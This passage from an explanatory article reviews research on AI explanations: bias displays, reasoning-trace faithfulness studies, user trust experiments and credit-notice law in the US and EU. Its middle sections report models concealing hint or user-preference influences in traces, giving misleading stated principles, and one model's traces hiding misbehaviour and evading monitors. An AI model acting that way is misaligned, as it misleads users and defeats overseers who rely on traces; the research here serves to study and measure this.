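| Making the bias less noticeable, with the same model | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

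The first row shows a success for calibration, because the model discriminated and people's trust in it fell, though a designer who hoped that explanations would increase trust might count it as a failure. The second row is close to Jacovi and colleagues' test of warranted trust, since the type of display stayed the same and trust rose when the model became fairer, although the fairer model was slightly less accurate (79.0% against 81.4%).

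In the third row, people trusted the model more when the display included curves showing how the output would change with each feature than when it was simplified, although the model was equally biased in both cases. A bank that chose the display people trusted more would pick the one that made discrimination harder to notice.

These effects are mostly small and concern ratings rather than decisions. Some participants called even the fairer model discriminatory just because sex was one of its features. People also trusted the model much more when they thought it would give them a loan, so their judgements of fairness depended partly on self-interest.

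Trust fell here and rose in the trust-junk experiment, although both gave people more information to look at. The difference is that the figures here showed how strongly each feature, including sex, had pushed the model towards approval or refusal. The charts in the trust-junk experiment showed how candidates compared with one another, but not how the model had used those facts. A Black man with excellent grades would have seen a chart placing his grades near the top, whereas an accurate attribution would have shown him that his grades had no effect and that his race and gender decided the outcome.

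A designer can check for this by imagining a fair model in place of the biased one. The figures for race and gender would change, but the candidate's charts, the similar candidates' exam results and the name of the university would stay the same, so they cannot help anyone tell the two models apart. This account of the difference has not been tested directly, because no experiment has yet compared the two kinds of display on the same model. It also assumes that the attributions are faithful, and the rule lists shown to students in Lakkaraju and Bastani's study were not.

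Even faithful attributions expose only faults that people can recognise. Anyone can object to a loan model that relies on sex, but Fok and Weld point out that an AI often makes mistakes for reasons that look sensible. Showing what a model relies on can therefore help people stop trusting a model that is generally unfair, but it does little to help them spot individual wrong outputs.

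## Can a language model explain its own answers?

Most of the explanations discussed so far came from a separate procedure or from the researchers, but a language model can explain its own answers. Suppose a loan officer gives a chatbot an applicant's business plan and asks whether the bank should lend. If the chatbot is a reasoning model, it first generates a reasoning trace, perhaps several pages long, and then generates its answer from both the plan and the trace, so the trace can influence the answer.

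The officer will often see a summary instead of the trace. According to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), these summaries are much shorter than the hidden reasoning, and a cheaper, less capable model typically writes them. If the officer asks "Why?" after reading the answer, the model will write a new explanation, which can't have influenced the answer because the answer already existed.

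A model's reasoning trace may leave out whatever settled the answer, and a summary may misreport an accurate trace. An explanation written afterwards may defend the answer with reasons that played no part in producing it. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons to doubt such explanations. A model generates an explanation by the same process as any other text, without a record of how it computed the answer. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer. Models also tend to agree with their users, which makes their explanations convincing whether or not they are faithful.

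### Hints that a trace leaves out

Researchers usually test a trace by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to that option, the hint evidently caused the change, and the researchers check whether the trace mentions the hint.

Turpin and colleagues used this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) and argued that the traces were systematically unfaithful. At that time, models reasoned step by step mainly when the prompt told them to. In 2025 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, ran a similar test on reasoning models, which produce a trace by default. Its paper, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, found that these models also used hints without mentioning them. Anthropic still considered traces useful for spotting bad behaviour, though not sufficient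 on their own.

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026, first circulated in 2025), Barez, Wu and colleagues argue that reasoning traces, also called chains of thought, are neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They argue that researchers who treat a trace as an explanation should test its faithfulness and report the result.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that the hint test does not distinguish unfaithful traces from incomplete ones. A trace condenses a vast computation into a few paragraphs, so it has to leave things out. They first repeated the test on three small models with three kinds of hint: a statement that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, the answer placed in the prompt's metadata, and black squares marking the answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, at least 80%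 of the traces did not mention the hint, much as in earlier studies.

They then asked whether these traces had nevertheless contributed to the answers. Suppose the loan officer adds that her manager likes the applicant, and the model switches from refusal to approval, writing a trace about strong sales forecasts. The forecasts may have had no effect on the decision, or the remark about the manager may have led the model to write about the forecasts, which may then have led it to approve the loan.

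To separate these possibilities, Zaman and Srivastava mixed inputs and traces. Let p(x, c) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer when it receives input x and trace c. Let x_h be the input with the hint added, and c_h the trace the model wrote after seeing the hint. Then

direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

In an invented example, the probability of approval is 10% with the original question and trace. It rises to 30% if the officer adds the remark about her manager but the model keeps the original trace, so the direct effect of the remark is 20 percentage points. It rises to 40% if she leaves out the remark but the model receives the trace that the remark produced, so the indirect effect is 30 points. That trace makes approval more likely even though it doesn't mention the manager.

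With the professor hint, the indirect effect was distinguishable from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, but it was larger than the direct effect in only some cases. In a cruder test, Zaman and Srivastava replaced the whole trace with three dots. In many settings, this changed the answer for more than 20% of the traces that had failed the hint test, and in one setting for 60%, so those traces mattered to the answer. In most settings, though, the answer stayed the same for a majority of the traces that had failed.

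Zaman and Srivastava's other main argument is weaker. They generated many traces for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k traces mentioned the hint. For one model with the professor hint, this reached almost 90% with 16 traces, which they take to mean that single traces are merely incomplete. But the chance of at least one mention rises with k whenever a mention is possible. If each trace independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, 16 traces would reach 89% (1 − 0.87¹⁶). Zaman and Srivastava answer that the figure hardly rose for the other two kinds of hint, so the kind of hint seems to determine whether a model can report it, but the loan officer would still see only one trace.

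The program that decided whether a trace mentioned the hint was also unreliable. It found only 31% of the mentions that people found, and only 36% of the mentions it reported were real. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their tests on traces that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

The reply shows that a trace can help cause an answer without mentioning the hint, but not that the officer can learn what she needs to know from such a trace. If her remark about the manager changed the decision, a trace about sales forecasts doesn't show her that the model would have rejected the same plan without the remark, even if the forecasts also contributed to the answer.

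### Hints that arrive through email and files

A chatbot that can search its user's messages may pick up a hint that isn't in the user's prompt. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models with public weights in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the model has information that reveals the user's politics. This information came from the user's message or from a tool, such as an email search. It either stated the user's preference outright or left the model to infer it, for example from the user's browsing history.

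The researchers counted how often an answer followed the preference, and how often the trace then recorded a decision to tailor the answer. From these they calculated how often a model adapted to its user without a record:

unrecorded adaptation = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose trace records the decision)

If half of the answers follow the preference and 40% of their traces record it, then 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of all answers follow the preference without a record of it in their traces.

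All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the information came from a tool than when the same wording came in a message. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points, and telling the models that their reasoning would be monitored did not reliably close it. All 15 also recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the preference. The older hint tests put the hint in the user's message, so they may overstate how complete traces are when an assistant works through someone's files.

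A model can also change what a document says without recording the change in its trace. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models to summarise invented reports, some of which made claims that conflicted with what the models had learned. They use "faithfulness" to mean accuracy about the source, rather than about the model's own computation. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model summarised 69.6% of the conflicting reports acceptably when it answered directly, but only 54.3% when it reasoned first. GPT-4o's most common failure was to discuss the report's structure or style in the trace without mentioning that the summary would alter the report's claim.

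A model may also fail to report an influence that appears in its reasoning trace. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that reasoning already in the trace affected models' answers, but the models did not acknowledge it. An explanation that a model writes afterwards is therefore not a reliable guide to the trace.

### Predicting the model's other answers

Hint tests also become less useful as models improve, because a capable model is less likely to change its answer when a prompt mentions a professor's opinion. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures what an explanation reveals instead of what it omits. If an explanation accurately describes how a model decides, a reader should be able to predict the model's answers to similar questions better with it than without it. This resembles judging a feature attribution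 by how well it predicts the effect of changing the input, except that the explanation is ordinary prose.

The test has four steps:

1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers find a similar patient in the same dataset, who differs in at most two recorded features.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees the first patient and the answer, and predicts what the first model will say about the similar patient. It makes one prediction without the explanation and one with it.
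4. The first model answers the question about the similar patient, which shows whether each prediction was right.

The score, called Normalized Simulatability Gain, is the share of the predictor's errors that the explanations remove:

gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, the score is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.3, which means they remove three in ten errors. The same nine-point gain from a starting accuracy of 90% would score 0.9, because only ten points were left to gain. A score of 0 means the explanations did not help, and a negative score means they made predictions worse.

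Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets on subjects such as health, income and ethics. They averaged the results over five predictors. Explanations helped the predictors for every model, with gains of 11% to 37%, or about 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. The gain was largest on questions about diabetes (43%) and smallest on moral dilemmas (6%).

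Even a perfect explanation couldn't produce a gain of 100%, because a model may answer the same question differently on different runs. For Qwen3-32B, one of the 18 models, always predicting the most likely answer would have produced a gain of 78%. The model's explanations produced a gain of 36%, so inconsistent answers account for only part of the shortfall.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors into a wrong prediction, with the highest rates among the smallest models. One of these explanations came from GPT-5.2, which had to decide whether a vehicle should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue straight and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so the men died in both cases. A reader who believed the stated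 principle would have predicted that the vehicle would continue straight, and would not have known that the victims' sex mattered. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation for the same question.

In predictions of people's income, misleading explanations became more common when the two people differed in education or occupation, but were about equally common whether or not they differed in sex or race. The wider results therefore do not show that models mainly conceal social bias, even if the previous case might suggest it. Mayne and colleagues think most failures reflect the difficulty of describing how the relevant features combine.

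An explanation might improve predictions just by listing sensible considerations, without revealing anything particular to the model that wrote it. To check this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer:

| Family | Gain from the model's own explanations | Gain from another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
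| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanations did better than borrowed ones in every family, by margins larger than chance would readily produce. This counts against the view that models have no access at all to how they decide. A reasoning model could have an advantage because it can draw on its own trace, but the Gemma models produce no trace and still had a small advantage. The more striking result is that borrowed explanations provided 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of what the predictors learned was available to any capable model that knew the question and the answer.

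The predictors were all language models, so although the experiment shows that the explanations contained useful information, a busy loan officer might not extract it. Every question had two possible answers, and the models had no obvious reason to conceal anything. The gain is also an average, and Mayne and colleagues warn that it is no guarantee when safety depends on a single explanation.

### What people do with traces and explanations

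*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* tested people who mostly couldn't check the answers they were given. The participants, who had finished high school, judged an AI's answers to eight difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants were scored on whether they correctly judged each answer to be right or wrong, and they earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

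The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other groups also saw one of the following: the reasoning trace, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was correct, or arguments for and against it. A different model from the one that solved the problems wrote the arguments after being told to defend the answer or argue both sides. The first two columns show the percentages of right and wrong answers that people accepted. The last column shows the paper's measure of "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

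| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | "False trust" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

The paper concludes that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative" and that they increased false trust compared with the answer alone. Its own figures contradict the claim about false trust, which was highest among people who saw no explanation. The paper acknowledges this in a footnote and attributes it to their limited knowledge of the subjects.

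Traces made almost no difference to how many wrong answers people accepted (55% with traces and 53% without, calculated from the accuracy figures elsewhere in the paper). But people who saw traces accepted many more of the right answers. They accepted right answers 21 percentage points more often than wrong ones. The gap was the same for people who saw arguments for and against, but only 6 points for people who saw just the answer. The paper's description fits the one-sided arguments better, since people who saw those accepted more of both the right and the wrong answers.

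People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments for and against, so this display is the most promising of the five for someone who mainly needs to catch errors. However, each percentage in the first two columns comes from only about 100 judgements, so differences of up to roughly 14 points between groups could be due to chance, including the 7-point fall from 54% to 47%.

The advantage would also depend on how often the AI was wrong. If it were right nine times in ten, and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment, people shown traces would judge about 72 answers in 100 correctly, and people shown arguments for and against would judge about 66 correctly. Arguments against a right answer also persuade some people to reject it.

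Participants said that 83% of the one-sided arguments had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, although the model that wrote the arguments had not produced the answers. They said the same of only 57% of the traces, the messy text that preceded the answers. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they didn't, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Feeling that they understood was therefore no sign that participants were judging well, though the difference may arise partly because unhelpful traces more often accompanied wrong answers.

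### Sources and contradictions

People can use an explanation to catch an error if it gives them something to check. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) compared explanations with links to sources. Each of their 308 participants answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, participants saw a response from a fictional AI, which was right on half of the questions. The researchers varied whether the response included an explanation, three sources, both or neither. The explanations gave reasons why the answer was supposedly true and were not presented as descriptions of how the model had produced it.

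| What people saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without any support, people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones. This is probably because the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study got right, so Theta's wrong answers often matched what people already believed.

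Explanations made people more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, and this difference was statistically significant. People who saw answers with only sources were right about 53% of the time overall, compared with 48% for answers with only explanations and 45% for answers alone. Adding an explanation to the sources raised agreement with wrong answers from 68% to 77%.

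Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer on a seven-point scale. Explanations without sources averaged 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones, so their ratings gave almost no indication of which answers were right. Responses with sources but no explanation averaged 4.45 for right answers and 3.90 for wrong ones.

Sources probably helped because people could check the answer against independent evidence, the kind of verification that Fok and Weld consider essential. But participants opened a source in only 22% to 28% of cases, so many people still relied on the response itself. The sources in this study were also real and relevant, whereas an evaluation of AI search engines cited by Kim and colleagues often found inaccurate sources and unsupported statements. A link to such a source could mislead anyone who doesn't open it.

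People could also catch errors by noticing contradictions. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People agreed less with wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or absent. The contradictions arose naturally, so those three questions may have differed from the others in other ways. The contradictions were also easy to spot in a short paragraph, and might be harder to spot in a trace of several pages, where the conflicting statements could be far apart.

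*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) tries to make longer reasoning easier to check. The system prompts a model to divide its work on a mathematical problem into steps, each with a goal, the facts it uses and an intermediate result. A user can click on a step to see which earlier steps it depends on, and correct a mistake there. The model then continues from the corrected step and keeps the earlier work. Users rated this format as more useful and easier to use than an ordinary trace, but the ratings don't establish that users caught more errors.

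Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating a model's explanation as an argument for a person to weigh, without assuming that it describes how the model decided. A doctor could ask for the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and then make the decision herself. The false-trust experiment gives this idea tentative support. However, this approach only helps people judge whether an answer is right. An auditor who wants to know whether an applicant's sex influenced a refusal needs a faithful account, which a balanced argument about the applicant's finances would not provide. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that it is unsafe to act on an unfaithful explanation of a model.

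### What developers publish about faithfulness

The companies that build the leading models can test their raw traces, while most outsiders can't. In November 2026 Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, reviewed what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October. They looked for tests of three ways in which a trace can be unfaithful:

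| Problem | Test |
|---|---|
| The model settles on an answer first, and the trace makes up a justification | Plant a hint and see whether the trace mentions it |
| The model needs to generate the text to reach its answer, but the words do not reflect the computation | Alter or remove parts of the trace and see whether performance falls |
| The exact wording carries information that an ordinary reader can't see | Reword the trace without changing its meaning and see whether performance falls |

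No single test covers all three. Davies and Bearman rated each company's disclosures on faithfulness as partial, and no company published the full set of tests. Anthropic's latest reports include scores for "unfaithful thinking", which appears consistently but less often in its more powerful models. OpenAI reported that the traces of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, were less faithful in some scenarios than those of an earlier model. Google DeepMind has studied faithfulness in separate research but doesn't cover it systematically in its safety reports. The companies use different definitions and tests, so their results can't be ranked against one another.

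This is still more than was available in 2025, when Anthropic wrote in its report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable dedicated tests for the faithfulness of reasoning. Mayne and colleagues quote that statement as a reason for developing their own measure.

The companies publish more about monitorability, how well someone can detect a model's misbehaviour by reading its traces. OpenAI reported that monitorability decreased substantially for GPT-6 Astra. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes the company's explanation that the traces contained less "incriminating information about the model's misbehavior" than those of earlier models.

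A reasoning trace can be monitorable without being fully faithful. Suppose an AI agent sets out to delete a company's records, and its trace contains the plan but not the emailed instruction that prompted it. The trace is an incomplete explanation, but a monitor that reads it can still stop the deletion. Similarly, a trace that omits a professor's hint about a trivia question is unfaithful by the standard of the hint tests, but the omission would not hinder a safety monitor.

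OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, based largely on tests that instructed the model to do so. It reports no evidence of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and says Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate safety and security restrictions. But Davies and Bearman report that Astra can complete many more tasks without a reasoning trace. Even a faithful trace format would not explain how the model did those tasks, because the reasoning never appears as text.

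Davies and Bearman want companies to let qualified outsiders see raw traces and check the published scores. Companies have reasons to restrict this access, since competitors could train their own models on the traces, and the traces sometimes contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. The scores are for raw traces, but the loan officer sees only a summary. Even if outsiders verified the scores, someone would also have to test the summary against the trace before she could know whether to rely on it.

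## What do people affected by a decision need from an explanation?

A loan officer can compare an explanation with the application, but a rejected applicant usually sees only the decision and whatever the bank sends with it. Applicants may want to know why the bank refused, whether they have grounds to contest the refusal, and what to change before applying again.

The main reason for a refusal, the grounds for contesting it, and the change that would have led to approval can all be different. Suppose a bank refuses someone credit, and their short credit history lowered their score the most. They can't dispute that and can only wait for their history to lengthen. They can contest a debt that the bank's records still list after they repaid it, even if it lowered their score by only a few points. And a slightly higher income would have got them approved, although their income was already above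 average.

An explanation of how to get a different decision can hide unfair treatment. If a bank's lending model gives women lower scores than men with the same finances, the bank could truthfully tell each woman it refuses that it would have approved her if she had less debt. She would know what to change, but not that she had grounds for a complaint.

### Finding a change that reverses the decision

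Counterfactual explanations are meant for the applicant who wants to know what to change. As Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) describe in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, an algorithm searches for a case that is close to the original but on the other side of the model's decision boundary. If x is the application, f(x) its score and t the score needed for approval, the algorithm looks for an altered application x′ that solves

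minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≥ t and x′ ∈ A

where d measures the size of the change and A is the set of changes that the applicant could feasibly make.

Take an invented model with income and debts in thousands:

score = income − 2 × debts + 4 × years in current job

The bank approves scores of 36 or more. An applicant who earns 40,000, owes 11,000 and has been in the same job for three years scores 40 − 22 + 12 = 30. Several changes would be just enough:

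| Change | New score |
|---|---|
| Debts fall to 8,000 | 40 − 16 + 12 = 36 |
| Income rises to 46,000 | 46 − 22 + 12 = 36 |
| Time in job rises to 4.5 years | 40 − 22 + 18 = 36 |
| Debts fall to 9,500 and income rises to 43,000 | 43 − 19 + 12 = 36 |

All four counterfactuals are true, because there are many ways to cross the boundary. Which one is smallest depends on the distance measure d. Measured in money, cutting debts by 3,000 is a smaller change than earning 6,000 more. But if incomes typically differ by 20,000 between applicants and debts by 5,000, the rise in income is the smaller change relative to those typical differences (0.3 compared with 0.6). Neither measure takes into account that this applicant might have 3,000 in savings and no prospect of a pay rise.

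Restricting the search to feasible changes stops the bank from advising people to become younger, but it also keeps age and sex out of every explanation, even if they affected the score. Someone who suspects discrimination needs information that this search excludes, such as whether the bank would have approved the same application from a man.

The bank can easily check a counterfactual by running the model on the altered application, but the result assumes that nothing else changes. If the applicant moves to a new job that pays 46,000, their time in the job falls to zero and their score falls from 30 to 24. The bank may also have retrained the model by the time they apply again.

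### Advice that is both useful and stable

People might expect a bank to give nearly identical applicants nearly identical explanations. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that no single attribution method can always do this and also always point to a useful change. They call a method recourse sensitive if its attributions direct users to a limited change that would alter the decision in a way that matters to them. A method is robust if a small change in the input never causes a large change in the attributions. (The model stays the same here, unlike in the work on rankings that change with retraining.)

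A simplified example with one feature shows why the two properties conflict. A bank approves loans of up to 10,000 because they are small, and loans of 20,000 or more because borrowers secure them on a house. It refuses everything in between. Applicants are willing to change the amount by up to 6,000.

A rejected loan applicant who asked for 11,000 should ask for less, and one who asked for 19,000 should ask for more, so a useful attribution for the amount is negative for the first and positive for the second. If the attribution changes gradually between these amounts, it must be zero somewhere. An applicant who asked for that amount isn't told whether to ask for more or less, although a change of 6,000 or less would have got them a loan. If the attribution is never zero, it must jump from negative to positive, and two applicants who asked for almost the same amount get opposite advice.

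The theorem is about what a method can guarantee for every model. Advice can still be both useful and stable for a particular model, such as "earn more" when a higher income always raises the score. But Fokkema and colleagues give counterexamples for LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, and their result also covers counterfactual explanations. One way to avoid this problem is to give a set of answers instead of one. The bank could tell everyone who asked for about 15,000 that it would approve either 10,000 or 20,000, so a tiny difference between requests would not reverse the advice.

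### Ranges instead of single values

A counterfactual can also give a range, such as debts between 5,000 and 8,000, which leaves the applicant more room to choose. Röber and colleagues tested such intervals with 236 people who estimated house prices with an AI's help. One group saw no explanations, while the others saw feature importance scores, single counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals.

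In the first part, participants saw each house's features, the AI's prediction and any explanation before giving their own estimate. People who saw intervals came significantly closer to the true prices than people who saw no explanations. The paper describes intervals as clearly superior to the other explanations, but the differences between the three types of explanation were not statistically significant.

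Participants then had to guess what the AI would predict for other houses, and no explanation made a significant difference. This task is the most relevant to a refused applicant, who has to work out how the model would respond to a different application.

In the last part, participants decided for each house whether to use the AI's estimate or their own. When all ten features of the house were visible, the interval group chose the AI significantly more often than the group without explanations, but this difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the features.

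Röber and colleagues interpret the first of these results as behavioural evidence of greater trust. Participants did rely on the AI more, but they didn't necessarily get better at judging when to rely on it. Choosing the AI more often probably helped them in this task, because they tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves.

The participants were also more like advisers than people trying to reverse a decision about themselves. Röber and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that only 7% of papers proposing ways to generate counterfactuals had evaluated them with users, so there is little evidence on whether applicants can act on them.

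### What US lenders must tell refused applicants

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its principal reasons in an adverse action notice. The duty dates from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to Shanklin and colleagues, it is meant to discourage lenders from discriminating and to help applicants improve their applications or correct errors.

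Under *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official interpretation of Regulation B, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant would find it puzzling. The comment gives the age of a car as an example.

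A short list of factors therefore satisfies the rule, as long as those factors actually contributed to the decision. A notice may say "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short. It need not say how much any factor mattered or give a counterfactual. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons, though it considers more than four unlikely to help.

The reasons must also come from the part of the process that the applicant failed. If a lender refuses an applicant because of a fixed rule, such as one against lending to people with a past bankruptcy, it must name the bankruptcy. An accurate explanation of the AI model's score would not be enough. If the applicant passed the scoring stage and a loan officer then refused them, the notice must give the factors the officer considered.

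A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, covers information from outside sources. The lender must disclose any credit score it used and up to four, or in some cases five, key factors that lowered it. But the CFPB treats these factors as reasons for the score, not for the refusal, so they can't replace the principal reasons for the refusal. *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that a borrower's rights after a lender looks at their rental history depend on how the lender obtained it. If it came in a consumer report, the lender must identify the company that supplied the report.

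Lenders must still give reasons for their decisions, despite recent changes in federal policy. In 2022 the CFPB stated that these reasons must be accurate even when lenders use complex algorithms. It withdrew this guidance in 2025, but Shanklin and colleagues note that the underlying rules still apply. In April 2026 it published a rule that changed other parts of Regulation B from 21 July. According to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the rule eliminates the "effects test", narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying, and restricts special credit programmes.

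The effects test allowed people to challenge a practice that looked neutral but put a protected group at a disadvantage. PYMNTS reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending. An applicant can still learn from a notice that rental history counted against them, but the new rule leaves them fewer grounds to contest its use. Treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic remains illegal. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, by the NCLC, a consumer law organisation that opposes the change, reports a federal lawsuit seeking to overturn the rule.

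### How a bank might choose the reasons

Regulation B doesn't require any particular method for selecting the principal reasons. In the CFPB's two examples, a lender can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either of people who only just passed or of all applicants.

Shanklin and colleagues examine a method for complex models that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed, and for which the bank later filed a patent application. It has four steps:

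1. Group related features into factors that an applicant would recognise, such as several measures of credit history.
2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
3. Use a version of the Shapley value to divide the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score among the factors.
4. Name the factors with the largest shares in the notice.

The reasons an applicant sees can depend on the reference profile. In the invented model above, the applicant scores 30. If the reference is someone who just passes, with an income of 40,000, debts of 9,000 and 3.5 years in the job, debts account for 4 of the 6 missing points and time in the job for 2. If the reference is a very strong applicant, with an income of 50,000, debts of 8,000 and eight years in the job, time in the job accounts for 20 points, income for 10 and debts for 6. A notice with two reasons would mention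 debts in the first case but not in the second.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the legal setting supports comparing applicants with a reference close to the approval threshold. The notice explains why the bank refused the applicant instead of approving them, and one of the CFPB's examples uses people who just passed as the reference. Applicants also learn more from seeing where they fell short of qualifying than from being compared with the best applicants. The Wells Fargo method allows a reference near the threshold, but its published illustration uses a profile at a favourable 75th percentile on every factor.

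The setting doesn't settle how to treat factors that act together. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and high use of available credit add 4 to a measure of risk, but only when both are present. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5, each independently:

| Factor | Share under the bank's method | Fall in risk if the applicant corrects only this |
|---|---|---|
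| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent enquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of credit | 2 | 4 |

A notice with two reasons would list missed payments and recent enquiries, but correcting either of the other two factors would help the applicant more. If the bank had the wrong figure for the applicant's use of credit, nothing in the notice would prompt the applicant to check it.

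Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone doesn't solve the problem. If a model applies a penalty when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so this ranking gives both factors zero even though together they account for the whole penalty. Shanklin and colleagues therefore leave the choice of ranking open and say that a bank using Shapley shares should explain why they are the right basis for a notice. Regulation B requires the principal reasons to be accurate, but it doesn't define "principal" precisely enough to settle which ranking to use.

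A list of the data a bank used can help an applicant find and contest factual errors. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that, from 1 January 2027, Colorado will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan or account, and to let them correct mistakes. But a long list of accurate data doesn't show which items affected the decision, so customers also need a notice of reasons.

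### What the GDPR requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The leading case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that the customer's credit score was good. Explaining why it was good would not have told her why the company refused her.

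The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that a person whose credit was assessed automatically was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data (CJEU, 2025). A complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not meet this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must also enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

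This standard requires an explanation to be both faithful and clear. A plausible story about the score would fail because it doesn't describe the procedure used. A list of model weights would also fail, even if faithful, because the customer couldn't follow it. The court does not say how to measure faithfulness, so the disagreements between measures remain unresolved.

The judgment suggests that it could be enough to tell a person to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. But a single counterfactual may not be enough for the person to challenge a decision, since it can leave out a factor they would want to dispute. A bank that relied on counterfactuals would be safer giving several and including factors the applicant can't change.

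A company may object that an explanation would reveal a trade secret. According to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025), it can't simply refuse to explain, but must take the matter to an authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

The GDPR's rules on decisions based solely on automated processing can cover a credit score that a loan officer reads before deciding. In *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the law firm Arthur Cox describes a 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA that widened the rules' reach by treating the production of a credit score as an automated decision in itself if a lender "draws strongly" on it. If the officer gives the score little weight, the GDPR right may not apply.

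### What the AI Act adds, and when

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets further duties for "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. Three of its articles concern explanation, but only one gives a right to the applicant:

| Article | What it requires | Start date for credit scoring |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | The developer must make the system transparent enough for the bank to interpret its output and use it appropriately | 2 December 2027 |
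| 14 | The system must allow people to oversee it, interpret its output correctly and override it | 2 December 2027 |
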